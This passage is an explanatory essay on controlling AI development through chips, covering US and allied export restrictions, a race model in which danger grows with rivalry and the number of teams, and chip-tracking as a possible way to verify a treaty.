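A government can impose the same safety rules on every AI company within its borders but not on companies abroad, though it can try to slow them down. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and the Netherlands and Japan have limited exports of the machines for making them. Rönn favors controlling AI through chips because so few companies design and produce them. He imagines chips that can't be used to train a model until its developer has shown that the model is safe, though he admits this isn't realistic yet. For now his own company only tracks where chips are.

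States use export controls to compete in the race, not to agree to stop it. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when no team knows its own skill or its rivals', the danger depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so controls that cut the field from four teams to two but doubled the enmity between them would not reduce the danger. Commercial pressure also weakens the controls. In January 2026 the American government began to consider sales to China of the H200, a powerful chip made by Nvidia, under a deal that gives the government a quarter of the proceeds.

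Technology that can locate chips might be more useful in a treaty, because each rival could check that the other wasn't secretly training a larger AI model. Each side would also learn how far ahead or behind it was, which in the same model of the race makes both take more risks unless the treaty holds.
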